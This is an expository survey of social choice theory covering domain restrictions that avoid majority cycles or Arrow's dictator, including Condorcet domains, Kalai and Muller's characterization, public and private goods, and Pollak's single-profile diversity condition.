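Majority rule can work even when the alternatives don't lie on a line. In 1966 Amartya Sen proposed a weaker condition, value restriction, which requires that any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks best of the three, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle alternative on the line worst. So do the preferences of people along a road who each want a polluting factory as far from home as possible, because none of them ranks the middle site best. The condition also holds when everyone ranks the same alternative either best or worst of the three. Different triples may satisfy the condition in different ways.

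To see what the condition excludes, divide the six strict orderings of three alternatives into two sets:

- *abc*, *bca*, *cab*
- *acb*, *cba*, *bac*

The first set is Condorcet's pattern and the second is the same pattern with the cycle reversed. Within each set, every alternative takes every place exactly once, so preferences that include a whole set break value restriction. If each set is missing an ordering, value restriction holds, because any ordering in the first set agrees with any in the second about the place of exactly one alternative. For example, *abc* and *acb* both put *a* first, and if they are missing, none of the remaining orderings does. Value restriction therefore excludes exactly those preferences that contain Condorcet's pattern, in either direction, on some triple.

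If majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, any two of these majorities share a voter. The three shared voters have the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, so a majority cycle requires all three rankings. This gives a theorem that Puppe and Slinko (2024) include in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report*. If each voter may hold any ordering from a given list of strict orderings, majority rule is transitive for every odd number of voters if and only if the list satisfies value restriction on every triple.

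Majority rule needs a stricter condition if voters can rank alternatives as tied or if their number can be even. Ken-ichi Inada, and Sen together with Prasanta Pattanaik, identified it in 1969. If voters may hold any orderings from a list that can include ties, majority rule yields an ordering for every number of voters exactly when each triple satisfies "extremal restriction". This means that if someone ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, then anyone who prefers *z* to *x* must have exactly the reverse ranking, *zyx*. Mama and Baby violate this condition, because Mama ranks cold above warm above hot and Baby prefers hot to cold but likes warm best. To choose a winner, it is enough that strict majority preferences never form a cycle. For that, each triple has to satisfy extremal restriction, value restriction or "limited agreement", which means that the triple contains two alternatives,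 one of which everyone ranks at least as high as the other.

These theorems concern domains in which each voter may hold any ordering on a list, whatever the others hold. A domain can also restrict which orderings occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a domain in which at least two of three voters always share the same strict ordering. With three alternatives, 96 of the 216 profiles without ties meet this condition, and all six orderings occur among them. Majority rule returns the shared ordering, and it has no dictator provided that each voter's ordering sometimes differs from that of the other two.

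### Condorcet domains

A Condorcet domain is a set of strict orderings that satisfies value restriction on every triple. Much of the research concerns maximal domains, where adding any other ordering would make a cycle possible. In *Constructions of Large Condorcet Domains*, Puppe and Slinko (2026) explain the interest in maximal domains as a compromise, since they guarantee transitive collective preferences and give voters as much freedom as that guarantee allows.

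There are many such compromises. Puppe and Slinko report 18 essentially different maximal domains for four alternatives and 688 for five. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023) used a supercomputer to list all of them for up to seven alternatives in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*. One well-known family orders the voters, rather than the alternatives, along a line. For example, if voters are ordered by income and each pair of tax rates divides them at a single point, the median voter's entire ranking is the majority ranking. These "single-crossing" preferences need not be single-peaked, and they allow even fewer orderings in one profile, at most 46 for ten alternatives.

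Some Condorcet domains are larger than the single-peaked domain. For eight alternatives, the single-peaked domain has 128 orderings and the largest Condorcet domain has 224. For ten, the single-peaked domain has 512, and *New Record-Breaking Condorcet Domains on 10 and 11 Alternatives* (2023) reports a Condorcet domain with 1,082. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026) continues the search for larger ones. Even 1,082 orderings are only 0.03 percent of the strict orderings of ten alternatives.

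According to Puppe and Slinko, the single-peaked domain is the only maximal Condorcet domain in which every alternative is ranked first in some ordering, some pair of orderings are exact opposites, and a series of swaps between neighbouring alternatives can turn any ordering into any other without leaving the domain. These are natural requirements if people's opinions can range from one extreme to the other.

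### More than one dimension

The cycle can return if the bears also care how sweet the porridge is. Each bear still has one ideal point, now on a chart of temperature against sweetness, and likes recipes less the further they lie from it. Three recipes, *a*, *b* and *c*, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle on this chart. One bear's ideal is near *a* and slightly towards *b*, another's is near *b* and slightly towards *c*, and the third's is near *c* and slightly towards *a*. Their rankings are therefore *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, which produce a majority cycle. Elkind and colleagues draw a placement of this kind for Condorcet's profile.

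Black's theorem requires people to compare the alternatives along one shared dimension, but most political choices involve several considerations at once. Looser, many-dimensional definitions of single-peakedness do not help much, because they exclude so few preference profiles. Elkind and colleagues prove that under one such definition, every profile with up to four alternatives is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile with up to sixteen is single-peaked in three.

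### What deliberation changes

Discussion might lead people to a shared dimension even if it doesn't lead them to agree. People discussing electricity, for instance, may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They could then disagree about which is best while all seeing the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the original questions again.

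The nine polls covered thirteen issues with three to five alternatives each. Most concerned electricity in Texas, and others included the British monarchy and a proposed Australian republic. For each issue, the researchers found the line on which the largest share of participants had single-peaked rankings, and recorded that share. With four alternatives, any strict ordering is single-peaked on a third of the possible lines, so that share must be at least a third, however random the participants' preferences.

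| Issues, by how much public attention they had received | Alternatives | Floor | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with little | 4 | 0.333 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Three with a moderate amount | 4 or 5 | 0.333 or 0.133 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| Three with a lot | 3 | 0.667 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across all thirteen issues the average rise was 0.101. List and colleagues had expected little change on the prominent issues, reasoning that people had already discussed them. But the starting share of 0.751 on those issues is not far above the floor of 0.667, so it is weak evidence that earlier public debate had given preferences much structure. On the seven least familiar issues the share rose to about 0.63 on average, so more than a third of participants still did not fit the best line.

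Black's theorem therefore does not apply directly to these groups. The practical benefit has to come from preferences that are nearly single-peaked, and there is some evidence for it. Among a million randomly generated profiles of three alternatives, those closer to being single-peaked more often had an alternative that no other beat.

The share rose more among participants who ended the weekend better informed, by 0.147 on average, compared with 0.052 among the less informed. On the three prominent issues, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. This suggests that people were learning about the issues and not merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked, though the measure of knowledge was a short factual quiz.

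Growing agreement does not explain the rise. The researchers' index of agreement about the best alternative increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that the discussion caused the rise, since people also had time to read and talk at home. But in the New Haven poll, half of the participants discussed the local airport first and the other half discussed sharing tax revenue first. Comparing the two halves indicated that most of the rise came from the on-site discussions.

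## Restricted domains that still force a dictator

Value restriction describes when majority rule always produces an ordering, but Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule. A Condorcet cycle on a domain therefore does not prove that there must be a dictator, because some other rule may still meet all of Arrow's conditions there. Single-peaked preferences avoid the theorem, but most of the domain restrictions that economists assume do not.

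### A rule for Condorcet's three rankings

Suppose that two people may each hold only *abc*, *bca* or *cab*, the rankings in Condorcet's example. One aggregation rule follows the two people on any pair they agree about. When they disagree about a pair, it puts *b* above *a*, *a* above *c* and *c* above *b*.

There are nine profiles. In three of them the two people have the same ranking, and the rule returns it. The other six are profiles of disagreement. Each row of this table stands for two of them, since either person may have either ranking:

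| One person | The other | Both prefer | The rule adds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | *bca* | *b* to *c* | *b* over *a*, *a* over *c* | *bac* |
| *abc* | *cab* | *a* to *b* | *a* over *c*, *c* over *b* | *acb* |
| *bca* | *cab* | *c* to *a* | *b* over *a*, *c* over *b* | *cba* |

The result is always an ordering, even though the rule's defaults for disagreement form a cycle (*b* over *a*, *a* over *c*, *c* over *b*). Any two different rankings on the list agree about exactly one pair, and always rank it opposite to the rule's default. Their agreement therefore reverses one step of the cycle, which leaves an ordering.

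The rule satisfies weak Pareto by construction, and it satisfies independence because it ranks each pair separately. Nobody is a dictator, because in the first row the person with *abc* prefers *a* to *b* and loses, while the person with *bca* prefers *c* to *a* and loses.

We can add a third person who may hold any of the same three rankings but whose ranking does not affect the result. In six of the domain's 27 profiles, including Condorcet's own, each person has a different ranking and majority rule produces a cycle. The rule for the first two people still returns an ordering every time. It respects unanimity because whenever all three people agree, the first two do. The third person is not a dictator either, because the rule returns *abc* whenever the other two both hold it. The rule therefore meets every condition except unrestricted domain.

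Ignoring a voter is hard to defend, and this domain doesn't require it. One rule lets the majority decide *a* against *b* and *b* against *c*, but puts *a* above *c* as soon as one person prefers it. For Condorcet's profile this gives *abc*. The rule could produce the cycle *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a* only if nobody held *abc*. But then at least two people would share either *bca* or *cab*, and their majority would break the cycle. The opposite cycle would need two people with *bca* and two with *cab*, but there are only three people. This rule treats all three people alike, though it favours *a* over *c*. Blair and Muller, in *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, characterise the domains that allow rules in which every voter has some power.

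### Kalai and Muller's characterization

Kalai and Muller (1977) identified exactly which domains allow a rule without a dictator. They assume that individual and overall rankings have no ties, and that each person may hold any ranking from a common list, regardless of which rankings the others hold.

By their first theorem, a list that admits a rule without a dictator for two people also admits one for any larger number, and vice versa. Going up from two is easy, because the rule can ignore everyone else, as in the example. To go down from four or more, they start with a rule without a dictator and let one person's ranking fill two places, which gives one merged rule for each pair of places. If every merged rule had a dictator, the original rule would follow some person whenever two people had the same ranking, and Kalai and Muller show that it would always be the same person. Two alternatives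 can be ranked in only two ways, so at least two people always agree about them. By independence, the person the rule follows would then decide every pair in every profile, which contradicts the assumption that there was no dictator.

The step from three people to two needs separate arguments. For instance, majority rule for three people has no dictator, but if one person casts two of the three votes, that person always wins. For this step, Kalai and Muller fix the third person's ranking in advance, which makes that person a phantom voter.

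Their second theorem gives the test for two people. Call a pair of alternatives trivial if every ranking on the list orders it the same way. Let *R* be a set of ordered pairs, where including (*x*, *y*) means that person 1 is decisive for *x* over *y*. The following conditions apply whenever people can disagree about *x* and *y* and about *x* and *z*:

1. Suppose *xyz* and *yzx* are both on the list. If *R* contains (*x*, *y*), it contains (*x*, *z*). If it contains (*z*, *x*), it contains (*y*, *x*).
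2. Suppose *xyz* is on the list. If *R* contains (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *z*), it contains (*x*, *z*). If it contains (*z*, *x*), it contains at least one of (*y*, *x*) and (*z*, *y*).

The list is "decomposable" if some *R* meets both conditions and contains every trivial pair in both directions, plus at least one, but not all, of the other ordered pairs. A list admits a rule without a dictator if and only if it is decomposable.

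The conditions describe how decisiveness spreads from one pair of alternatives to another. If person 1 holds *xyz* and person 2 holds *yzx*, both prefer *y* to *z*. So if person 1 is decisive for *x* over *y*, person 1 also gets *x* over *z*, as in the standard proof of Arrow's theorem. On a decomposable list, this spreading stops before one person is decisive for every pair.

For the three-ranking example, let *R* contain just (*b*, *a*), (*a*, *c*) and (*c*, *b*). No pair is trivial. For the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, every requirement in the two conditions starts from one or more of the pairs (*a*, *b*), (*b*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*). *R* contains none of these, so it satisfies both conditions and the list is decomposable. In Kalai and Muller's construction, person 2 is decisive for *x* over *y* whenever (*y*, *x*) is not in *R*. Person 2 is therefore also decisive for the three pairs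 in *R*, so either person alone can put *b* above *a*, as in the example's rule.

If all six strict rankings are on the list, condition 1 applies to every arrangement of the letters, so if *R* contains one pair, it contains them all. This is Arrow's theorem for three alternatives without ties. But removing just one ranking, say *bac*, is enough to avoid a dictator. Society can then copy person 2's ranking, except that it puts *c* above *b* whenever person 1 does. The only remaining rankings with *b* above *c* are *abc* and *bca*. In both, *b* and *c* are neighbours, so swapping them does not change how either compares with *a*. Five of the six rankings of three alternatives therefore do not force a dictator, whereas a suitable list of six of the 24 rankings of four alternatives does.

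This last rule also shows that the characterization guarantees little, because the list counts as non-dictatorial even though person 2 can lose on only one comparison.

Kalai and Muller also prove that the decomposable lists are exactly those that admit a voting procedure without a dictator in which nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking. These procedures respect unanimity, and the winner does not change when losing alternatives drop out. Voters may submit only rankings on the list, so nobody may submit *acb* in the three-ranking example. Busetto, Codognato and Tonin extend the characterization to rules whose overall ranking may contain ties in *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*.

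### Saturating domains

Most economic problems have infinitely many alternatives, which makes checking every possible set *R* impractical. Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite (1979), in *Social welfare functions when preferences are convex, strictly monotonic, and continuous*, gave an easier condition to check that guarantees a dictator. Le Breton and Weymark state it for the case where each person may hold any ordering from the same list, and the orderings may now include ties.

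A free triple is a set of three alternatives that people may rank in any combination of orders. Two pairs of alternatives are connected if a sequence of pairs leads from one to the other and each pair in the sequence forms a free triple with the next. A domain is saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and every two nontrivial pairs are connected.

Suppose {*x*, *y*} and {*u*, *v*} are connected through two further alternatives, *p* and *q*. The free triples are {*x*, *y*, *p*}, {*y*, *p*, *q*}, {*p*, *q*, *u*} and {*q*, *u*, *v*}. Each has a local dictator, and neighbouring triples share a pair, so the same person must dictate over all four, and therefore over both {*x*, *y*} and {*u*, *v*}. In a saturating domain the same person dictates over every nontrivial pair. On a trivial pair everyone has the same preference, so weak Pareto gives the dictator's preferred result there too.

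A saturating domain doesn't need the chain property, which requires every pair to belong to a free triple, because weak Pareto determines the social ranking of trivial pairs. Suppose everyone ranks *a*, *b* and *c* above *d* but may order those three in any way. No free triple contains *d*, yet the person who dictates over *a*, *b* and *c* is a dictator over all four alternatives. The earlier domain with two blocks, {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*, *e*}, is not saturating, because no chain connects the pair {*d*, *e*} to the other pairs on which people can disagree.

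### Public goods

Public goods are goods that everyone shares, so each alternative is a single bundle for the whole group. Suppose a town chooses a number of parks and a number of libraries, and let (1, 4) mean one park and four libraries. To keep the example simple, fractions are allowed. Economists usually make three assumptions about preferences over such bundles:

- *Continuity*: preferences do not jump when a bundle changes only slightly.
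- *Strict monotonicity*: more of one good with no less of any other is better.
- *Convexity*: if one bundle is at least as good as another, any mixture of the two is at least as good as the other.

These assumptions rule out many preferences. Nobody may prefer (1, 4) to (2, 4), for example. But the preferences that remain are varied enough that Arrow's other conditions still force a dictator.

The bundles (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) form a free triple, because differences in taste can produce all 13 weak orderings of them. Someone who values parks and libraries equally compares the totals, which are 5, 4 and 5, and ranks (2, 2) last. Someone who cares mainly about whichever good is scarcer compares the smaller amounts, which are 1, 2 and 1, and ranks (2, 2) first. Someone who cares mostly about parks ranks (2, 2) in the middle.

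The middle bundle has to lie below the straight line between the other two. If (3, 3) replaces (2, 2), the triple is no longer free. The midpoint of (1, 4) and (4, 1) is (2.5, 2.5). By convexity, this midpoint is at least as good as the worse of the two bundles. Since (3, 3) contains more of both goods than the midpoint, nobody can rank it last.

The remaining step is to connect the nontrivial pairs. A pair is trivial when one bundle contains at least as much of everything as the other and more of something. Any two other pairs can be connected through two extra bundles, one with a great many parks and no libraries, and the other with a great many libraries and no parks. If these extra bundles are large enough, the bundles in the pairs lie below the line between them, and the necessary triples are free. Bundles that already lack one of the goods need an extra step. The domain is therefore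 saturating, so any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. Kalai and colleagues state the result for three or more public goods, and Le Breton and Weymark show how the proof works for two.

A fixed budget can allow a rule without a dictator. If parks and libraries cost the same and the town must spend exactly its budget, the affordable bundles all lie on a straight line. People who strictly prefer mixtures then have single-peaked preferences along that line, so majority rule produces a transitive ranking when the number of voters is odd. With three goods, the affordable bundles fill a triangle, so there is no longer a single line along which everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

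Le Breton and Weymark report results for several other restrictions:

| Alternatives | Permitted preferences | Must there be a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles of two public goods | Each person values each good at a constant positive rate | No |
| Bundles of three or more public goods | The same | Yes |
| Positions on two or more issues | Each person prefers positions closer to an ideal point | Yes |
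| Lotteries over three or more prizes | Each person maximises expected utility | Yes |

In the first row, a single number describes each person's preferences, the rate at which that person would trade parks for libraries. People can be put in order by that rate, so the rule can follow the person in the middle. A third good adds a second rate, and people no longer fall into a single order with someone in the middle. The row about ideal points covers the bears who cared about both the temperature and the sweetness of their porridge. Majority rule gave them a cycle, and any alternative that handles all such preferences also has to give up one of Arrow's other conditions.

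For lotteries and similar mixtures, some researchers have dropped the requirement that the overall ranking be transitive but kept convexity. Convexity and continuity still guarantee a best option. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) characterises the domains on which such rules can treat everyone alike.

Finding out more about people's tastes may not help much either. Suppose a survey asks people which of two bundles they prefer, for any finite number of pairs, and everyone gives the same answers. Each person may still have any continuous and monotonic preferences that fit those answers. Le Breton and Weymark describe a theorem by the economist James Redekop which implies that a dictator is still unavoidable, because the remaining preferences are varied enough to force one however long the survey is.

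### Private goods

With private goods, each person receives a separate share. The easiest case is a single pie divided among selfish people. Only one preference profile is possible there, and ranking divisions by their smallest slice meets Arrow's remaining conditions.

That one profile can contain a majority cycle. For example, three people sharing a pie cut into six equal pieces might compare three divisions: *x* gives them 3, 2 and 1 pieces, *y* gives them 1, 3 and 2, and *z* gives them 2, 1 and 3. The first two people prefer *x* to *z*, the first and third prefer *z* to *y*, and the last two prefer *y* to *x*. The smallest share is one piece in each division, so the rule ranks all three equally. This is a second domain with a Condorcet cycle and no dictator, and it is much smaller than the first.

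Selfishness restricts preferences far less when there are several goods, as in Arrow's example with two commodities. Le Breton and Weymark show that a dictator is unavoidable under these conditions:

- There are at least two divisible goods.
- Each person may have any selfish preferences that are continuous, convex and strictly monotonic in that person's own goods, whatever preferences the others have.
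- One person's bundle does not limit what the others can receive.
- Every person always receives some amount of at least one good.

The proof for public goods does not carry over directly to selfish people, because each person ranks distributions only by their own bundle, so the possible orderings differ from person to person. Chaining free triples together still proves that one person dictates over every pair of distributions that each individual could rank either way. But anyone who gets more of every good in one distribution than in the other must prefer that distribution, so this argument does not cover that pair.

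A third distribution can extend the dictator's power to the remaining pairs. Suppose the dictator receives (3, 3) in one distribution and (1, 1) in another. The bundle (4, 0.5) has more of the first good than either and less of the second, so the dictator could rank it above both, below both, or between them. We can choose the other people's bundles in the same way. The dictator then prevails in both comparisons with the third distribution and therefore, by transitivity and independence, on the original pair.

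This step is why the last condition on the list is needed. No bundle fits between an empty bundle and another bundle in this way, because any bundle with something in it is better than nothing. If people can receive nothing, a rule without a dictator exists. Le Breton and Weymark give a two-person version due to Kim Border. The rule ranks distributions in which both people receive something highest, and orders these by person 2's preferences. Next come distributions in which only person 1 receives something, ordered by person 1's preferences, and then those in which only person 2 does, ordered by person 2's preferences. The distribution in which nobody receives anything comes last. Person 2 is not a dictator, because the rule ranks person 1 having everything above person 2 having everything, and person 2 prefers the reverse.

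This is a poor escape because person 2 still decides every comparison in which both people have something. There may also be no best distribution under the rule. When fixed amounts of each good are shared out, moving goods from person 1 to person 2 is always an improvement until person 1 has nothing left, and then the distribution ranks below all those in which both have something. Le Breton and Weymark report a theorem by Campbell showing that if the overall ranking must have a best alternative in every closed and bounded set of distributions, there has to be a dictator even when people can receive nothing.

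*Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (Kalai and Ritz, 1980) describes all the families of permissible preferences that allow a rule without a dictator when people are selfish. As with Kalai and Muller's lists, these families are the same for any group of two or more people.

### When the goods are limited

In practice, one person's share does limit what the others can receive. Suppose two people divide ten units of each of two goods. If person 1's possible bundles are (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2), person 2 is left with (8, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 8). Person 1 may rank these three distributions in any order. Person 2 cannot rank the second distribution last, because (6, 6) lies above the line between the other two bundles. For the same reason, with two people and two goods, no triple is free for both people, meaning that each could rank it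 in any order.

A dictator is still unavoidable if every available distribution gives everyone some of every good. Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton proved this by adapting the argument about chains. Arrow's proof needs fewer rankings than a free triple provides, and they found a two-person version in which person 2 never ranks the middle distribution last. They then used overlapping triples, each free for at least one of the two people, to show that a dictator over one pair of distributions is a dictator over every pair.

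Requiring everyone to have the same taste in goods can allow a rule without a dictator, even if that taste varies between profiles. When the total amount of each good is fixed, a rule can rank equal division first and otherwise follow person 1's preferences. This rule satisfies weak Pareto because, with shared convex tastes, no other division of the same goods is better for everyone. Person 1 is not a dictator, but only because the rule ranks equal division first whatever person 1 prefers. People with the same taste can still disagree about distributions, since they can receive different bundles. Redekop showed that when the totals are not fixed, there must again be a dictator if everyone always receives something and the shared taste can vary enough between profiles.

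Indivisible goods give similar results. Suppose a college assigns one room to each of several students, who care only about their own room and may rank the rooms in any way. With three students there are six assignments, which fall into two groups of three. Within a group, each student has a different room in every assignment, so the group is a free triple. Any two assignments from different groups give some student the same room, so weak Pareto never applies between groups. A rule can therefore follow one student's preferences within the first group and another's within the second, and rank every assignment in the first group above every assignment in the second. With four or more students, free triples link the groups, and Bordes and Le Breton proved that one student must dictate over all the assignments.

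## One fixed profile and Pollak's diversity condition

The theorems about public and private goods all concern domains with many profiles. Some welfare economists rejected that starting point, arguing that a society has only the preferences its members actually hold, so it needs an overall ranking only for that one profile, and comparisons with other profiles are irrelevant.

Ian Little made this objection in 1952, a year after Arrow's book came out. He wrote that if tastes change, we may expect a new ranking of the alternatives, but the change in the ranking need not be related to the change in tastes in any particular way. We have "a new world and a new order". Paul Samuelson pressed the same point in 1967 in defense of what economists now call the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function, which Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Samuelson developed. It gives each possible state of a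 society a number, with higher numbers for better states. Samuelson wrote that Bergson needed only one of the 2,197 profiles that three people can have over three alternatives, and that it could be any one of them.

Amartya Sen replied in 1977 that Samuelson conceded most of what Arrow wanted by saying "it could be any one". If there has to be a ranking for whichever profile a society turns out to have, the domain is unrestricted. Samuelson was really rejecting any condition that links the rankings for different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, side with Sen and call the number of profiles a red herring. On this reading the dispute is about independence, because independence ties the overall ranking for one profile to that for another.

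### Independence with a single profile

With a single profile, every rule satisfies independence trivially, as in the earlier example of selfish people dividing a pie.

Suppose two people have the rankings *abc* and *cab*, and no other profile is possible. The Borda count gives *a* five points, *c* four and *b* three, so the overall ranking is *acb*. This is an ordering, and it respects the shared preference for *a* over *b*. Neither person is a dictator, because the overall ranking puts *c* above *b* although person 1 prefers *b*, and *a* above *c* although person 2 prefers *c*. The Borda count violates independence on larger domains, but it cannot do so here, because a violation requires two profiles.

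Condorcet's three rankings are just as easy to handle. The three people never all agree on how to rank a pair, so weak Pareto requires nothing, and we can rank *a*, *b* and *c* as tied. To prove an impossibility theorem for one profile, we therefore have to replace independence with some other condition.

### Neutrality

The replacement is neutrality, which requires a rule to treat pairs of alternatives alike when people's preferences over them are alike. Its general form applies across profiles. For any two profiles *p* and *q* in the domain, and any alternatives *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, if each person ranks *x* against *y* in *p* as they rank *z* against *w* in *q*, then the overall ranking of *x* against *y* in *p* must match that of *z* against *w* in *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "strong neutrality".

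Independence is the special case in which the two pairs are the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out. If the two profiles are the same instead, we get single-profile neutrality:

> For all *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*: if every person ranks *x* against *y* as that person ranks *z* against *w*, then the overall ranking of *x* against *y* is the same as that of *z* against *w*.

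This condition rules out the Borda ranking *acb* in the two-person example. Person 1 prefers both *a* and *b* to *c*, while person 2 prefers *c* to both. Neutrality requires the overall ranking to settle these two disagreements the same way, but *acb* matches person 1's preference between *a* and *c* and person 2's between *b* and *c*. Majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any other method that only counts how many people prefer each alternative in a pair.

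Arrow's proof needs several profiles to show that a group that gets its way on one pair of alternatives also gets its way on another, but neutrality allows the same step within a single profile. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that the first half of the standard proof, in which decisiveness spreads to every pair, amounts to a statement of neutrality. Arrow derived neutrality, while the single-profile theorems assume it. Samuelson thought this assumption indefensible and argued against it with an example about sharing chocolates.

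### The replies to Samuelson

Two replies to Samuelson appeared in 1976. Parks (1976) concluded in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences* that a Bergson–Samuelson function must either compare different people's utilities or be dictatorial. Kemp and Ng (1976) independently concluded in *On the Existence of Social Welfare Functions* that no reasonable function of this kind can be based only on individual orderings. Both papers used a fixed profile and a form of neutrality.

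Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize the presentation of both papers. They find many loose ends and an irrelevant topological framework in Kemp and Ng's argument, and they describe Parks's paper as terse. Pollak gave the clearest version three years later, in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice* (1979). He started from Kemp and Ng's work and did not at first know about Parks's.

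None of these results can hold for every fixed profile. For Condorcet's three rankings, a tie among all three alternatives satisfies neutrality as well as Arrow's other conditions. The theorems therefore require enough variety within the profile.

### Pollak's diversity condition

Pollak's name for his condition was "unrestricted domain over triples". It uses three placeholders, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and a pattern is a list of orderings of them, one for each person. The condition is:

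> For every logically possible pattern of individual rankings of *X*, *Y* and *Z*, the fixed profile includes three different alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* that each person ranks the way the pattern has that person rank *X*, *Y* and *Z*.

Pollak's condition requires every pattern of individual rankings of three alternatives to occur within a single fixed profile, each for some three of the available alternatives. In a domain with a free triple, all these patterns occur over the same three alternatives, but in different profiles.

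Here is a small example for two people, leaving out patterns with ties. Person 1 ranks five alternatives *abcde*, and person 2 ranks them *daceb*. If we call person 1's ranking of any three alternatives *XYZ*, there are six possible rankings for person 2, and each of them occurs:

| Alternatives used as *X*, *Y*, *Z* | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 2's ranking of the placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
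| *a*, *c*, *e* | *ace* | *ace* | *XYZ* |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *abc* | *acb* | *XZY* |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | *ade* | *dae* | *YXZ* |
| *b*, *c*, *e* | *bce* | *ceb* | *YZX* |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | *abd* | *dab* | *ZXY* |
| *b*, *c*, *d* | *bcd* | *dcb* | *ZYX* |

Relabelling the placeholders turns these six patterns into all 36 patterns without ties.

Pollak's theorem also uses a stronger form of neutrality, which he called "nonnegative responsiveness". Suppose that everyone who prefers *x* to *y* also prefers *w* to *z*, and that everyone who prefers *z* to *w* also prefers *y* to *x*. Then *w* has at least as much support against *z* as *x* has against *y*, and no more opposition. The condition requires that if *x* ranks above *y* overall, *w* also ranks above *z*. Neutrality requires this only when the same people support and oppose the first option in each pair.

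The theorem is that if a fixed profile satisfies Pollak's diversity condition, any overall ordering of the alternatives that satisfies weak Pareto and nonnegative responsiveness has a dictator. With one profile, a dictator is a person whose strict preferences all appear in the overall ordering.

Fleurbaey and Mongin state a version that assumes only weak Pareto and ordinary neutrality, because Pollak's diversity is strong enough to provide what else the proof needs. Suppose a group *G* gets *x* ranked above *y* although everyone outside *G* prefers *y* to *x*. By diversity, there are alternatives *a*, *b* and *c* such that everyone in *G* ranks them in the order *abc* and everyone else ranks *b* above both *a* and *c*. People's preferences over *a* and *b* match their preferences over *x* and *y*, so neutrality puts *a* above *b*. It follows that *a* is above *c*, by the same steps as in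 Arrow's proof.

Diversity guarantees such a triple for every way the people outside *G* might rank *a* against *c*. Neutrality then extends the result to every other pair, so *G* prevails whenever its members agree, whatever the others prefer. Arrow's proof needed a six-row table for this step, but with neutrality the first row is enough. The rest of the proof uses Condorcet's rankings to split a decisive group, as before, but now takes those rankings from three suitable alternatives in the fixed profile.

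### Two people

With two people, far less variety is enough. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) prove a version of the theorem using a condition they call "simple diversity". It requires only one triple of alternatives *x*, *y* and *z* such that everyone prefers *x* to *y*, but people disagree about how *z* ranks against *x* and against *y*. For two people, one must rank them *xyz* and the other *zxy*.

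They also use strong Pareto, which puts *x* above *y* whenever at least one person prefers *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*. Weak Pareto requires this only when everyone prefers *x*. They prove that no overall ordering satisfies strong Pareto, neutrality and non-dictatorship when two people's preferences meet simple diversity.

The proof first shows that whoever wins one contested pair is a dictator. Suppose person 1 prefers *x* to *y*, person 2 prefers *y* to *x*, and the overall ranking puts *x* above *y*. Take any alternatives *w* and *z* where person 1 prefers *w* to *z*.

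- If person 2 also prefers *w*, or is indifferent, strong Pareto puts *w* above *z*.
- If person 2 prefers *z*, the two people disagree just as they did about *x* and *y*, so neutrality puts *w* above *z*.

Person 1 therefore gets every strict preference. The same argument applies to person 2 if person 2 wins a contested pair.

It remains to show that somebody must win one. Take the triple that simple diversity provides, in which one person has *xyz* and the other has *zxy*. Both prefer *x* to *y*, so *x* is above *y* overall. There are three possibilities for *x* and *z*:

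1. If *x* is above *z*, the person with *xyz* has won a contested pair.
2. If *z* is above *x*, the person with *zxy* has won one.
3. If *x* and *z* are tied, then *z* is above *y*, because *x* is. The person with *zxy* prefers *z* to *y* and the other person does not, so the person with *zxy* has won a contested pair.

Every case has a dictator. The tie is impossible, because a dictator with the ranking *zxy* would have put *z* above *x*.

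Feldman and Serrano show that each assumption matters. They keep the profile in which person 1 has *abc* and person 2 has *cab*, and vary the overall ranking:

| Overall result | What fails |
|---|---|
| *a* above *b*, with *c* tied with each of them (majority rule) | The ties are not transitive |
| All three tied | Pareto, since both people prefer *a* to *b* |
| *acb* | Neutrality |
| *abc* | Non-dictatorship |

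If person 1 has *acb* instead, simple diversity fails, because the two people now disagree only about *a* and *c*. Majority rule then works, ranking *a* and *c* as tied and both above *b*.

### Why three people need more variety

A third person breaks this proof, because a contested pair can now have two people on the winning side. Feldman and Serrano give this profile:

- Person 1: *abcd*
- Person 2: *cabd*
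- Person 3: *acdb*

Simple diversity holds, because everyone prefers *a* to *b* and people disagree about how *c* ranks against *a* and against *b*. Majority rule nevertheless produces the ordering *acbd* and satisfies nonnegative responsiveness. No one is a dictator, because this ordering reverses person 1's ranking of *b* and *c*, person 2's ranking of *a* and *c*, and person 3's ranking of *b* and *d*.

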